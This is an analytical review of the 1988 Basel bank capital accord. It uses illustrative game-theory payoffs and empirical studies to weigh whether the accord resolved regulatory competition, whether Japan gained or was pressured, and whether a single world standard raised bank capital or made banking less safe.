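If B is strict, A gets 4 from being lax and 3 from being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 from being lax and 1 from being strict. A is better off being lax either way, and so is B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be strict does not help much, because each country gains a point by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own.

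A country can change the game with a market-access condition, a rule that foreign firms may operate there only if they meet its standard or an equivalent one. If A is strict and has such a rule but B is lax, B's banks can still undercut A's banks elsewhere, but they lose their business in A. Suppose this lowers the payoff for being lax alone from 4 to 2.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
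| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If one country is strict, the other now does best by being strict too, which yields 3 rather than 2. Once both are strict, neither gains by leaving, so the agreement holds without a court or treaty. But a country facing a lax one still does best by staying lax, which yields 2 rather than 1. When both are lax, neither has a reason to change on its own, because the condition doesn't affect a bank until some country has a strict standard that the bank could fail to meet.

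Each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, a strict rule is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A on average. A lax rule is worth 2 whatever B does. A should choose the strict rule only if *p* is above one half.

A country can also break the deadlock by moving first and making its choice hard to reverse. If A commits to the strict rule, B's best reply is to follow, and A gets 3. In the original game, the same commitment would have left A with 1. The American law of 1983 was partly a commitment of this kind, and the agreement with Britain meant that neither country would be strict alone. Together they also supervised New York and London, so their threat was more serious than one from either country alone.

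Such a condition works best when foreign firms need the market and believe the threat. Simmons describes one that worked and one that failed. American securities regulators required any company listed on an American exchange to use American accounting rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz adopted them to list in New York, its 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Many European companies still prepared American-style accounts to reach American investors. The condition that failed was in a 1988 law against money laundering, which let the president cut foreign banks off from the American payment clearing system if they refused to record large cash deposits and share information in drug cases. The Treasury opposed it, officials feared retaliation against American banks and the growth of rival clearing systems abroad, and little came of the threat. Foreign governments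 can see that excluding a foreign firm also harms the country that excludes it.

### The case that American politics drove the accord

Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that politicians propose international institutions to get out of difficulties at home, and sometimes design them to take from one country and give to another. Oatley and Nabors reject the idea that the accord came from a problem all countries shared.

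Oatley reports that the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil. The plan to rescue the debtors required $8.4 billion from the United States, as part of a 47% increase in the IMF's resources. Congress wanted stricter regulation in return, but the banks feared losing more business to Japan. An international standard let politicians satisfy both voters and banks, because it would require both American and Japanese banks to hold more capital.

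Oatley also denies that integrated financial markets require common capital rules. Each government can make its own banks as safe as it likes, and governments can agree on who supervises a multinational bank without adopting the same rules. On this view, a common ratio only removes the cost advantage of banks in laxer countries, so American banks gain what Japanese banks lose.

This argument leaves out contagion and, more importantly, the benefit to both countries of ending competition between their regulators. Even if *b* is zero in the formula above, so that no country cares about the safety of foreign banks, two identical regulators acting alone still choose 4% when both would prefer a common 6%. Each keeps its rule low for fear of losing business to the other, and neither gains any. An agreement on 6% would therefore benefit both. The accord could have been redistributive only if Japan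 was content with its old rule.

It may well have been. Suppose that *b* is 2 again and that Japan's regulator values safer banks at home less than the American one does, with *a* at 4 instead of 6. Acting alone, the United States chooses 4% and Japan chooses 2%, and the result is worth 16 to the United States and 18 to Japan. A common standard of 8% doubles the American figure to 32 but lowers Japan's to 16. Japan can't gain from a common standard at any level, because even the best one for it, 6%, is worth only the same 18. Japan would have no reason to accept 8% unless other countries offered it something or threatened it with something worse.

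Oatley and Nabors argue that regulators agreed because of a threat. They write that agreement came only after the United States used its power in financial markets "to eliminate the regulatory status quo". Once Japanese banks faced exclusion from New York, Japan could no longer choose to keep things as they were.

This account explains where the proposal came from better than Kapstein's. It fits the bargaining in Congress and the hostility to Japanese banks, and it explains why the Committee did little for three years. But it tends to treat the United States as a single actor with a plan. *US Foreign Policy and the Governance of Finance*, an archival study, finds that divisions between the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and Congress made it hard for the country to act that way, and that American officials had to reach agreement at home as well as abroad.

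### Singer on regulators under pressure

The political scientist David Singer's 2007 book *Regulating Capital* focuses on the regulators. They want to keep their independence, and they lose it when the legislature intervenes. Legislators may do so if banks fail and the public loses confidence, or if the industry complains that strict rules are driving business to foreign competitors. In normal times a regulator can find a capital requirement that avoids both problems.

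Suppose legislators would accept any capital requirement between 4% and 7%. After a banking crisis, they want at least 6%. Meanwhile, foreign banks with low requirements have been winning customers, and domestic banks start to protest any requirement above 5%. No national rule now satisfies both groups. The regulator can resolve this only by persuading foreign regulators to raise their requirements, which would let domestic banks accept 6% or more. Singer therefore expects regulators to seek common rules when confidence at home falls while foreign competition rises.

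Both things happened in the United States after 1982. The theory also explains why the Federal Reserve took the problem to Basel once Congress had passed a capital law, which the Fed had apparently hoped to avoid.

Japan's banks were gaining business abroad and had not lost the public's confidence. Under Singer's theory, Japan's regulators therefore had no reason to want a common standard, and they did not ask for one. The theory addresses why a regulator seeks an agreement, but not how other regulators are persuaded to join. Blom finds that Singer, like much of the literature, looks mainly at states.

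### When a financial centre can set the rule

Simmons tries to explain how the countries that were asked to follow behaved. The United States and Britain dominated international finance, so their regulators could adopt a new rule for domestic reasons and leave others to react. The outcome then depended on whether other countries had reason to copy the rule, and on whether the two dominant countries would suffer if they did not.

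| | Refusal would harm the centre | Refusal would do the centre little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Others have reason to copy | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body supplies information and training | Accounting rules for companies selling shares: markets spread the rule with little help |
| Others have reason to refuse | Money laundering: the centre applies political pressure, often through an international body | The rule is unlikely to spread |

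Simmons thinks other countries had reason to copy a capital rule because outsiders find it hard to judge whether a bank is safe, and a recognised standard gives them some information. Bernard Fraser, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in 1995 that once the G10 had adopted its requirements, banks from countries that did not follow risked looking inferior. Beyond some point, though, more capital costs a bank more than the extra reputation is worth.

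This is nearly the opposite of Dell'Ariccia's conclusion that a partial union gives outsiders less reason to join. The two arguments concern different customers. A company that borrows from a bank cares about the interest rate and very little about the bank's capital, so a bank with a lax rule can win its business. A bank that lends to another bank wants to be repaid, so it will prefer a borrower with a recognised capital ratio. A country outside the agreement gains when its banks lend to companies and loses when they borrow from other banks, and theory alone cannot show which matters more.

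The spread of the accord after 1988 supports Simmons. A 1994 survey of 129 countries found that all had some form of capital requirement and 92% reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Quillin, in a study of the accord's negotiation, writes that the standard spread without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political campaign. Regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it, and banks wanted to comply. Some of these countries may have adopted the rule without applying it strictly, as Simmons allows.

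Her account fits the original negotiations less well. She assumes that the dominant centre will keep its chosen rule whatever other countries do, and that competition seldom restrains it. But American agencies published their draft rules in 1987 and then waited for more countries to join before making them final. She also calls the negotiations that follow the centre's choice "merely splitting hairs", but one point under negotiation, the share of unrealised gains that Japanese banks could count as capital, decided how easily those banks could reach 8%. She finds market pressure far more important than political pressure in the case of bank capital, although American authorities were delaying Japanese banks' licences during the talks.

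### Did Japan gain?

Kapstein, Oatley and Nabors would probably agree on most of the events of 1987. They disagree about whether Japan and the other countries gained from the accord or gave way to pressure, which depends on what would have happened without it. The formula shows how much difference this makes. In every row of the table, *a* is 6 for the United States and 4 for Japan. The last row covers the case where a generous definition of capital lets Japanese banks report 8% when their real figure is 5%.

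| Outcome | US requirement | Japanese requirement | Value to US | Value to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country changes its rule | 4% | 2% | 16 | 18 |
| The United States tightens alone | 8% | 2% | 8 | 34 |
| Both adopt a real 8% | 8% | 8% | 32 | 16 |
| Both adopt 8%, with a concession to Japan | 8% | 5% (real) | 20 | 29.5 |

These invented numbers show how the two sides can disagree about the same deal. The deal in the last row makes both countries better off than they were under the old rules, but it leaves Japan worse off than if the United States had tightened alone, because Japanese banks would then have kept a large advantage over American ones. Exclusion from New York and London would be even worse for Japan. A country that signs to avoid exclusion is better off than if it had refused, but only because of the threat to exclude it.

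So it matters whether the United States would have gone ahead by itself, and the sources differ on this. In Blom's account, the 1983 law bound American banks whatever other countries did. Oatley says Congress made higher requirements at home depend on a successful agreement abroad. The agencies' delay in 1987 suggests that in practice Oatley is closer to the truth, at least for the new risk-weighted standard. If so, American banks were never likely to face strict rules alone, and Japan did not give up that advantage by agreeing to the accord. This supports the view that Japan gained, although Oatley would not put it that way.

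The evidence of pressure is still strong. It includes the delayed licences, the threat of exclusion and the testimony of officials whom researchers interviewed in 1992. The officials said that the American and British agreement had been a strong incentive for the rest of the G10 to overcome its reluctance. This evidence is hard to reconcile with an account in which regulators recognised a common problem and worked together to solve it.

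But the compromise on share gains shows that Japan did not simply accept American terms. Blom reports that off-the-record interviews from the 1990s contradict Oatley and Nabors's claim that the United States pushed the costs onto its competitors. The interviews are anonymous and Blom does not quote them on this point, so other scholars cannot check how much the officials interviewed knew, or whether they had reason to make the talks sound friendlier than they were.

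Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, goes further, drawing on interviews with regulators, bankers and officials in Japan and Britain to argue that Japan's Ministry of Finance had its own use for the accord. The ministry had not enforced capital standards tightly before 1988, and banks and other domestic interests limited what it could do. An international agreement let it justify policies that it might not have been able to impose by itself. On this account, the ministry suffered from outside pressure (*gaiatsu* in Japanese) but was also partly using it.

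Tamura's argument is plausible, but later events fit it poorly. A ministry that wanted higher capital for its own reasons should have enforced the new rule actively, yet Tamura finds that Japan fell short of the spirit of the accord throughout the 1990s. He attributes this to weak domestic institutions and regulators' unwillingness. Another possibility is that the ministry wanted more authority over its banks without much wanting them to hold more capital, which would fit its view in 1987 that they had enough.

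The case for coercion is weaker for the European members. The European Community's planned solvency ratio had the same two aims of sound banks and fair competition. Some legal scholarship that Blom reviews treats this European project as the main reason for the accord, and the American and British agreement as a catalyst. West Germany wanted a stricter definition of capital than the one it got, so on that point at least nobody forced it to be tougher than it wished. Smaller countries such as Switzerland resented being left out, but they objected to how the three largest powers had made the rule rather than to having a minimum.

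On the present evidence, pressure probably explains why Japan joined when it did, and the concession on share gains explains why it could accept the result. Kapstein's dilemma meant that most members stood to gain from an agreement, but it had existed for years without producing one.

Better evidence could change this judgement, and the most useful would be the Ministry of Finance's internal papers from 1986, before the American and British announcement. If they show that officials were already planning to raise real capital levels, Tamura's case becomes much stronger. If they show that officials planned to keep the 70% rule and avoid friction with other countries, which is how Blom describes the ministry's earlier standard, then the threat was the main reason Japan agreed. American licensing files could show whether officials delayed the Japanese applications because of the capital talks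 or for some other reason. The Federal Reserve's records might also show what it intended to do if Japan refused, which would help settle which row of the table Japan was comparing the deal with. Share prices are a separate test, because they show which countries' banks investors expected to gain.

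## The argument that one world standard makes banking less safe

Some lawyers and economists think a single world standard can make banks less safe, whereas writers who disagree about whether Japan gained from the accord mostly assume that it made banks safer. The critics generally accept that a bank with insured deposits needs a legal minimum of capital, but they would rather let countries set it in different ways.

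### One mistake in every country

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019) that a common rule leads banks everywhere to make the same mistake. Romano starts with the capital rules before the 2008 crisis, which required $40 of capital for a $1,000 mortgage, based on a 50% risk weight, but only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities. The capital required for one mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities.

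Similar rules applied in many countries, so banks in all of them had the same reason to buy the same assets. In January 2007, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of dollar-funded, asset-backed commercial paper (a kind of short-term debt), of which banks outside the United States sponsored $412 billion. When American house prices fell, banks in many countries lost money on the same assets. Following their risk models, they then sold at the same time, which pushed prices down further. In a lecture that the Global Network for Advanced Management wrote up in 2015, under the title *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, Romano suggested that the crisis might have stayed in the United States without these common incentives.

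Romano thinks the low weight for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when borrowers usually had good credit. It also suited governments that wanted to encourage home ownership. By the mid-2000s lenders were making many mortgages to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising, but the weight had not changed. Changing an international rule requires agreement among many countries, and Romano suspects that this discouraged regulators from trying.

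Suppose there are ten countries, and any capital rule has a 10% chance of containing an error serious enough to ruin the banks that follow it. If all ten countries use one rule, all ten banking systems have a 10% chance of failing together. If each country has its own rule and the errors are unrelated, the chance that even five fail together is below 0.2%, but the chance that at least one fails is 65%. Separate rules therefore produce more crises, most of them small. This is an improvement only if a crisis in one country usually stays there. If each national failure has more than about a one in ten chance of bringing down the other nine banking systems, separate rules cause worldwide crises more often than a single rule does.

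Defenders of the accord think this kind of contagion is common because banks lend so much to one another. Banking crises also spread across borders in 1931, when countries had no shared capital rule.

Banks may also behave alike even without regulation. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, agree with Romano that a lack of diversity is dangerous and criticise Basel III for ignoring it. But *Appreciating diversity*, an article on banking reform, lists their reasons for expecting banks to become similar anyway. A government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and a manager who loses money along with everyone else is less likely to be blamed. Romano accepts that banks herd, but replies that the accord showed them which assets to herd into. As evidence, Romano notes that banks held more mortgage securities, in more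 concentrated amounts, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did. That fits the argument, although banks also held some of these securities because they were packaging them for sale.

A harder problem for Romano's argument is that American regulators wrote part of the mistaken rule themselves. The United States was still moving to Basel II when the crisis began, and the low capital requirement for highly rated securities came from a separate American rule. Romano acknowledges that American regulators could have raised the requirement on their own, but politicians of both parties wanted more lending to poorer home buyers.

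The criticism also applies much less to a leverage ratio, which Romano says would not steer banks towards particular assets. Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes keeping the Basel framework but letting a country depart from it after other members have reviewed the change. They would monitor the results and could withdraw permission if the departure made the world's banks less safe. A country could, for example, replace risk-weighted requirements with a leverage ratio and a requirement to issue subordinated debt. The proposal is much less radical than abandoning international standards, and it would still need a body much like the Basel Committee to run it.

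### Equal rules for unequal supervisors

A common rule can do harm even if it is written without mistakes. Morrison and White (2008), in *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, model countries whose supervisors differ in skill. A skilled supervisor is better at keeping bad bankers out, so its banks can be safe with less capital, and the same equity can support more lending. A less skilled supervisor needs a higher capital requirement. If both must use the same requirement, it has to be high enough for the less skilled supervisor, and banking shrinks in the better-supervised country.

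Separate rules have a different drawback, which Morrison and White call cherry-picking. Good bankers prefer a licence from the skilled supervisor, which leaves the other country with weaker applicants and a smaller, poorer banking sector.

Suppose the banks in each country have equity of 60 and make only loans with a 100% risk weight. The less skilled supervisor must set a capital requirement of 10%, or 12% if the best bankers have gone abroad. The skilled supervisor must set 6% if the difference in skill is large and 9% if it is small. The table shows how much lending the equity supports.

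| | Skilled supervisor's country | Other country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference, separate rules | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Large difference, common 10% | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Small difference, separate rules | 667 | 500 | 1,167 |
| Small difference, common 10% | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Morrison and White's result that a common rule is better than separate rules when supervisors have similar skills, but worse when their skills differ widely. This makes the original accord among twelve mostly rich countries easier to defend than its spread to more than a hundred.

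The accord sets only a minimum, which answers part of the objection. With a minimum of 6%, each supervisor in the example could choose the requirement that suited its own banks. But both countries would then have the same rules as they would without the accord, so it would not stop cherry-picking. A minimum of 8% would still constrain the skilled supervisor when the difference in skill is large. In the published article, Morrison and White (2009) find that multinational banking weakens cherry-picking and reduces the damage from a common rule, so both problems matter less for the international banks that the accord was meant to cover.

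Countries also differ in whether they close failed banks quickly or keep them open or rescue them, a policy economists call forbearance. Acharya (2003), in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?*, argues that capital requirements should vary with forbearance, because under a uniform standard, forbearance in one country harms banks in countries that close failed banks quickly.

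For example, suppose two banks, one in the strict country and one in the forbearing country, each lend 100, have capital of 8 and pay 15% on equity. Each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would then lose a fifth of their money unless the government stepped in. Lenders in the strict country charge 5.4% to cover this risk. Lenders in the forbearing country charge 5% because they expect a rescue.

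- Strict country: (92 × 5.4%) + (8 × 15%) = 4.97 + 1.20 = 6.17
- Forbearing country: (92 × 5%) + (8 × 15%) = 4.60 + 1.20 = 5.80

The bank in the forbearing country has a 37-basis-point advantage, nearly as much as the 40 that Bank A gained in the earlier example from having half of Bank B's capital requirement. To remove that advantage, the forbearing country would have to raise its capital requirement from 8% to about 11.7%.

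Under a common 8% capital rule, the central bank that is stricter about closing failing banks can either let its banks lose business or become more forgiving. Acharya finds that central banks that care about their own banks' owners may choose the second, which produces "a regression toward the worst closure policy". An agreement on capital can therefore shift competition between regulators to a policy it does not cover.

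A forbearing country may set its capital requirement above the minimum, but a central bank that is close to its bank owners has little reason to do so. A better answer to Acharya's problem is for countries to agree on how to close failed banks as well. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (2026), Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements, accepts that capital requirements and the handling of failed banks are connected. He says that a country with an effective system for handling failed banks can manage with a lower capital requirement, other things being equal. He also reports that the largest banks' funding advantage has fallen since the 2008 crisis. If agreeing on closures can solve Acharya's problem, then the problem is an argument for more international agreement.

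The accord also leaves supervisors some discretion to adjust the rule to local conditions. But discretion can weaken a rule too. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) studied a 2011 exercise in which the European Banking Authority imposed a higher capital requirement on some banks, and found that these banks exploited discretion in how they calculated their capital.

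### Whether the minimum becomes a ceiling

Another complaint is that regulators struggle to require more than the agreed minimum. Negotiators have to choose a figure that reluctant members can accept, and banks can then describe anything higher as a handicap against foreign competitors. In 2010, for example, the chairman of the British Bankers' Association warned countries against adding their own requirements to the international ones. A year later, Admati and Hellwig complained in *Global "Level-Playing-Field" Arguments are Invalid* (2011) that bankers on both sides of the Atlantic were lobbying hard against stronger regulation and that the European Commission was hesitating even to apply Basel III in full. American banks now use a similar argument against rules that go beyond Basel III.

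Singapore's experience seems to support the complaint. Walter (2014), in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, recounts that Singapore's regulator set a minimum capital requirement of 12% in 1992, all of it tier 1 capital. Local bankers said this reduced their return on equity compared with foreign banks. Between 1998 and 2007 the regulator halved the tier 1 minimum but kept it above the Basel level.

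Most of Walter's evidence points the other way. In every year from 2005 to 2010, 53 of the 132 countries in his data had a minimum for total capital above Basel's, and countries that went above it usually stayed there. These countries were not necessarily stricter in practice. In the years after the Asian financial crisis, Indonesian banks reported capital ratios of around 20%, compared with about 12% for American banks, but the Indonesian banks under-reported their bad loans. Requirements above the minimum were also rare among the large, rich economies of the G7. The share of countries exceeding the tier 1 minimum fell from 17% in 1999 to 4% in 2005, before rising to 10% in 2008.

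So the minimum was not a ceiling worldwide, but it may have been close to one for the countries with the biggest banks. Even there, a low requirement is weak evidence against the accord, because if the regulator's dilemma is real, these countries might have required even less without an agreement.

The Committee's defenders say that it never intended its standard to be a ceiling. Hernández de Cos says countries "can, and should" go beyond the minimum to reflect their own risks. But if two-fifths of countries require more than the minimum, the accord may have made banks safer without achieving its other aim of creating a level playing field.

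### Official risk weights and market discipline

Rodríguez, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *International Banking Regulation* (2002) that official capital standards were replacing private checks on banks that had worked better. Before governments insured deposits, American banks advertised their capital in newspapers, and depositors demanded higher interest from banks that took too many risks. Banks also formed clubs with entry requirements. Some eighteenth-century Scottish banks had contracts that let them suspend withdrawals during a panic if they paid extra interest. Rodríguez cites figures showing that American banks failed less often on average than other firms between the end of the Civil War and the end of the First World War.

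Rodríguez accepts that deposit insurance makes some domestic capital regulation necessary. He objects to official risk weights because they encourage banks to look for assets that are riskier than their weights imply. He also says the 1988 accord encouraged short-term lending to banks, which contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998.

He would use a leverage ratio instead, and would require banks to issue subordinated debt, whose holders would have reason to watch the banks because they could lose their money. Each country would also apply its own rules to foreign banks' local subsidiaries. Rodríguez quotes the economist William Niskanen, who called the accord's authors a "cartel of central bankers" and complained that they had eliminated competition between national standards.

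Host-country rules would prevent a foreign bank's local subsidiary from using lax home rules to undercut domestic banks. But they would not stop its head office from lending across the border or winning business in other countries.

Rodríguez saw little need for anything more, because he thought a central bank could protect its own banking system from foreign panics by supplying money. The 2008 crisis exposed a gap in that reasoning, because banks outside the United States had borrowed heavily in dollars, which their own central banks could not create. Supplying money also could not by itself replace what banks had lost on bad assets.

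The crisis also weakens the case for relying on market discipline. In Romano's account, lenders in short-term markets outside the regulated banking system had no deposit insurance, so they had good reason to check the collateral. Instead they trusted the credit ratings on mortgage securities, making much the same mistake as the regulators. When they began to doubt the ratings, they could not tell which borrowers were sound and refused to lend to many of them.

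### What the 2008 crisis could test

If Romano is right, countries with a different kind of capital rule should have done better in 2008, because their banks had less reason to buy the same securities. If the common minimum was simply too low, countries that used the same risk weights but required a higher percentage of capital should have done better. If contagion was the main danger, how a country fared should have depended more on how much its banks had lent to weak banks abroad than on its own capital rule.

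The nearest evidence comes from comparing the United States and the European Union. Romano cites the economist Ashoka Mody, who finds that European banks were more leveraged than American banks before the crisis and in worse condition after it. Mody attributes their higher leverage partly to the lower requirements of Basel II, while American banks were still under Basel I and also had to meet a leverage ratio. This gives some support to countries that add a different kind of rule. But Mody also blames slow productivity growth in the euro area and the failure of European authorities to act as decisively as the Federal Reserve. The crisis also started in the United States, despite its leverage ratio.

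Researchers could run a better test with Walter's data by comparing the cost of bank rescues in the 53 countries with higher minimums to the cost in the other 79. Few of the 53 were in the G7, so many of their banks may have had little access to the American mortgage market and would have avoided large losses under any rule. A fair comparison would therefore include only countries whose banks could have bought mortgage securities as easily as German or British banks did.

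## Whether the 1988 accord raised capital and evened out competition

Regulators would have had little reason to agree on a common rule if banks ignored differences between national ones. There is fairly good evidence that banks pay attention to these differences. It is harder to show that the accord raised their capital, and harder still to show that it made competition fairer.

### Whether banks exploit lax foreign rules

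In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tracked the claims (loans and investments) that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared the yearly growth of these claims with what regulators had reported about their rules in three worldwide surveys. Claims grew faster when the banks' home country had strict rules on capital and other matters, and when the receiving country had lax ones. Other things being equal, claims grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest limits on the kinds of business a bank may do than in the country with the most. This was a large effect, since average growth was only 2.9%.

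Lax rules alone did not attract much money. Money flowed toward them much more strongly when the receiving country was rich and its laws protected property and lenders well. This fits Simmons's argument that outsiders care about a banking system's reputation as well as its costs.

The data describe banks from strict countries lending in lax ones, which is not quite the earlier example of Bank A taking a loan from Bank B. The accord measures capital across a whole banking group, so a bank cannot escape its home requirement just by lending abroad. Governments may also change their rules in response to flows of money. Houston and colleagues tried several statistical methods to rule this out, and their results held. After the 2008 crisis, though, foreign bank lending stopped growing. *Post-crisis International Banking* (Ichiue and Lambert, 2016) lists tighter regulation as a possible reason,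 although regulatory arbitrage should push banks in strict countries to lend more abroad.

In *When the cat's away the mice will play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) studied which firms received the loans, using data on 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking system. Their 2011 draft explains the method using the Czech Republic, where a subsidiary of the Belgian bank KBC dominates some towns and a subsidiary of Austria's Erste Group dominates others. Differences between these towns in which firms get credit may reflect differences between Belgian and Austrian rules. Banks that faced tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but smaller effect.

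That smaller effect is weak evidence about capital ratios, because the researchers measured capital regulation with nine questions about how a country defines and checks capital, none of them about the percentage it requires. An earlier draft with fewer firms, *Bank Risk-Taking Abroad* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2011), linked riskier foreign lending to lax home rules rather than strict ones. The conclusion seems to depend a good deal on the researchers' choice of sample and rules.

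The closest thing to an experiment comes from Britain, where the regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), gave each bank its own minimum capital ratio, ranging from 8% to 23%. These minimums applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to the British branches of foreign banks, because a branch is legally part of its parent and follows the home country's capital rule, which was typically 8%. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) covers 277 banks from 1998 to 2007, of which 173 were foreign branches. The FSA based its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, so changes in its requirements were largely unrelated to how much the bank wanted to lend.

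When the FSA raised capital requirements, the banks subject to them lent less. The foreign branches lent more, which offset about a third of that reduction.

So a regulator who acts alone loses business to foreign banks, but far from all of it. The loss might have been larger without the accord, because some of the foreign branches' home countries might have set capital requirements below 8%.

Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2016) found a similar pattern in a database of regulatory actions. Foreign banks lent more after a country tightened its capital rules, but not after it limited the size of mortgages relative to house prices. A mortgage limit can cover every lender in the country, including foreign branches, but a capital rule often excludes those branches. So for some purposes, a country can regulate loans instead of lenders and avoid the competitive problem without an international agreement.

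All this supports Kapstein's claim that regulators faced a real dilemma. Oatley and Nabors also assume that American banks lost business because of strict rules at home, so the evidence doesn't count against them.

### How far capital ratios rose

Ten years after the accord, the Basel Committee asked a group of researchers to assess its effects. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, considered more than 130 papers and collected capital ratios for the main G10 banks. The table shows how the national averages changed and how widely they were spread, as measured by the standard deviation.

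| Capital as % of risk-weighted assets | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Lowest country | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Highest country | 11.9 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The average capital ratio was above 8% before the accord began, and it rose by only 0.3 percentage points by the deadline at the end of 1992. Over the same period, the lowest national average rose by two points. A minimum should have this effect, because it puts pressure only on banks near or below it. The overall average rose mostly after 1992, when every country's average was already above 8%, so much of that increase probably had other causes. Banks in several countries were making good profits by the mid-1990s, and British and American supervisors were setting higher requirements for individual banks.

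Banks mostly raised their capital ratios by adding capital rather than by shrinking. Jackson and colleagues counted 96 cases, each covering one country's banks in one year between 1989 and 1996. Capital rose in 92% of them, and risk-weighted assets also rose in 76%. Some of the improvement was only nominal, because banks had moved assets off their balance sheets while keeping much of the risk.

To find out whether regulation caused the increase, researchers usually compare weak banks with strong ones. They assume that a bank has a target ratio and closes part of the gap each year:

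change in ratio = *α* × (target ratio − current ratio)

If *α* is 0.5, a bank with a ratio of 7% and a target of 9% adds one point in a year. Regulation may be having an effect if banks near the minimum rebuild their capital faster than others. Jackson and colleagues report that regulation seemed to have an effect in Britain, where a study of 94 banks found that those under regulatory pressure raised their ratios by 0.44 points more per quarter than the rest. A study of 154 Swiss banks found a very small effect.

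The estimates for the United States were much larger. From 1991 to 1993, undercapitalised banks there raised their capital ratios two to eight points a year more than well-capitalised banks did. But in December 1991 Congress passed a law that forced supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels, and researchers cannot easily separate its effect from the accord's. Shareholders and lenders also press a weak bank to rebuild its capital, whatever the law requires. No study could observe the same banks without regulation, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that none had proved that capital requirements raised capital ratios.

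In *The impact of the 1988 Basel Accord on banks' capital ratios*, Van Roy (2005) examined 576 commercial banks in six G10 countries from 1988 to 1995. He measured capital as a share of total assets, a ratio that a bank cannot raise just by swapping company loans for government bonds. Banks near or below the Basel minimum increased this ratio in Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States, but not in France or Italy. They did not take noticeably more or less credit risk. The results held when he added a measure of market discipline, but he had no data from before 1988 for comparison.

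The accord therefore probably raised capital at the weakest banks in some countries and had much less effect on average capital. Market pressure is only partly a rival explanation, because a common ratio made it easier for investors to see which banks were weak. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the accord may have strengthened market discipline in this way. Simmons gives a similar account of why other countries copied the accord.

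### Whether the accord caused a credit crunch

A bank can also raise its capital ratio by lending less. American banks cut their risk-weighted assets between 1989 and 1991 while economic growth fell sharply, and many people thought the new capital rules were partly to blame.

Jackson and colleagues describe conflicting American studies. Hall (1993) found that banks with lower capital ratios increased their lending more slowly in 1990 and 1991, but did not compare those years with earlier ones or allow for differences in loan demand. Berger and Udell (1994) used data going back to 1979 and found that only three of six types of lending behaved as the theory predicted. Lending on commercial property slowed more at banks with high capital than at those with low capital. There is also some evidence that the American leverage ratio constrained banks more than the Basel ratios did.

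Japanese banks in the United States offered a cleaner test. When share prices fell in Tokyo, these banks lost capital, but the fall did not reduce demand for property loans in California. The economists Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that the banks' American branches and subsidiaries lent less when the parent's capital ratio was low. Commercial property lending fell in California, New York and Illinois, although conditions in the three states differed considerably, and the drop in lending contributed to the decline in American construction.

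Their findings show that a shortage of bank capital can reduce lending, and that a shortage in one country can hurt borrowers in another. American regulators therefore had a reason besides competition to care about the strength of Japanese banks. This supports Kapstein's account and weakens Oatley's claim that each government could look after its banks by itself.

Japanese banks faced the same pressure. Ito and Sasaki (2002), in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that banks with lower capital ratios tended to issue more subordinated debt and reduce lending between 1990 and 1993. It is less clear how much this hurt the economy. In one model that Jackson and colleagues cite, the reduced supply of loans lowered Japanese output only slightly in those years.

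The accord probably did reduce lending by some weak banks, as one would expect of a capital rule. The claim that it caused the American recession is poorly supported. None of these studies counts the bank failures that extra capital may have prevented, so they cannot show whether the lost lending was worth it.

### Whether competition became fairer

National capital ratios moved closer together until 1992 and then apart again, as the table above shows. By 1996 the spread was as wide as in 1988, but even the lowest national average was above 9%, so the differences no longer came from countries falling short of the minimum.

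Differences in the cost of equity remained, however. Zimmer and McCauley estimated that between 1984 and 1990 shareholders required a return of 12% after inflation from American banks but 3.2% from Japanese ones. If both countries' banks fund 8% of a loan with equity and pay the same for debt, the American bank's funding costs 8% × (12% − 3.2%) = 0.70 percentage points more. If only half of the 8% is equity and the rest costs the same in both countries, the gap is 0.35 points. For comparison, Bank A in the earlier example gained 0.40 points from having half of Bank B's capital requirement. Economists disagree about how to measure the cost of equity, but on these estimates the accord left in place a large advantage for Japanese banks.

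A Cato Institute summary asserts broad agreement that the accord failed to even out competition, but offers no data. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way.

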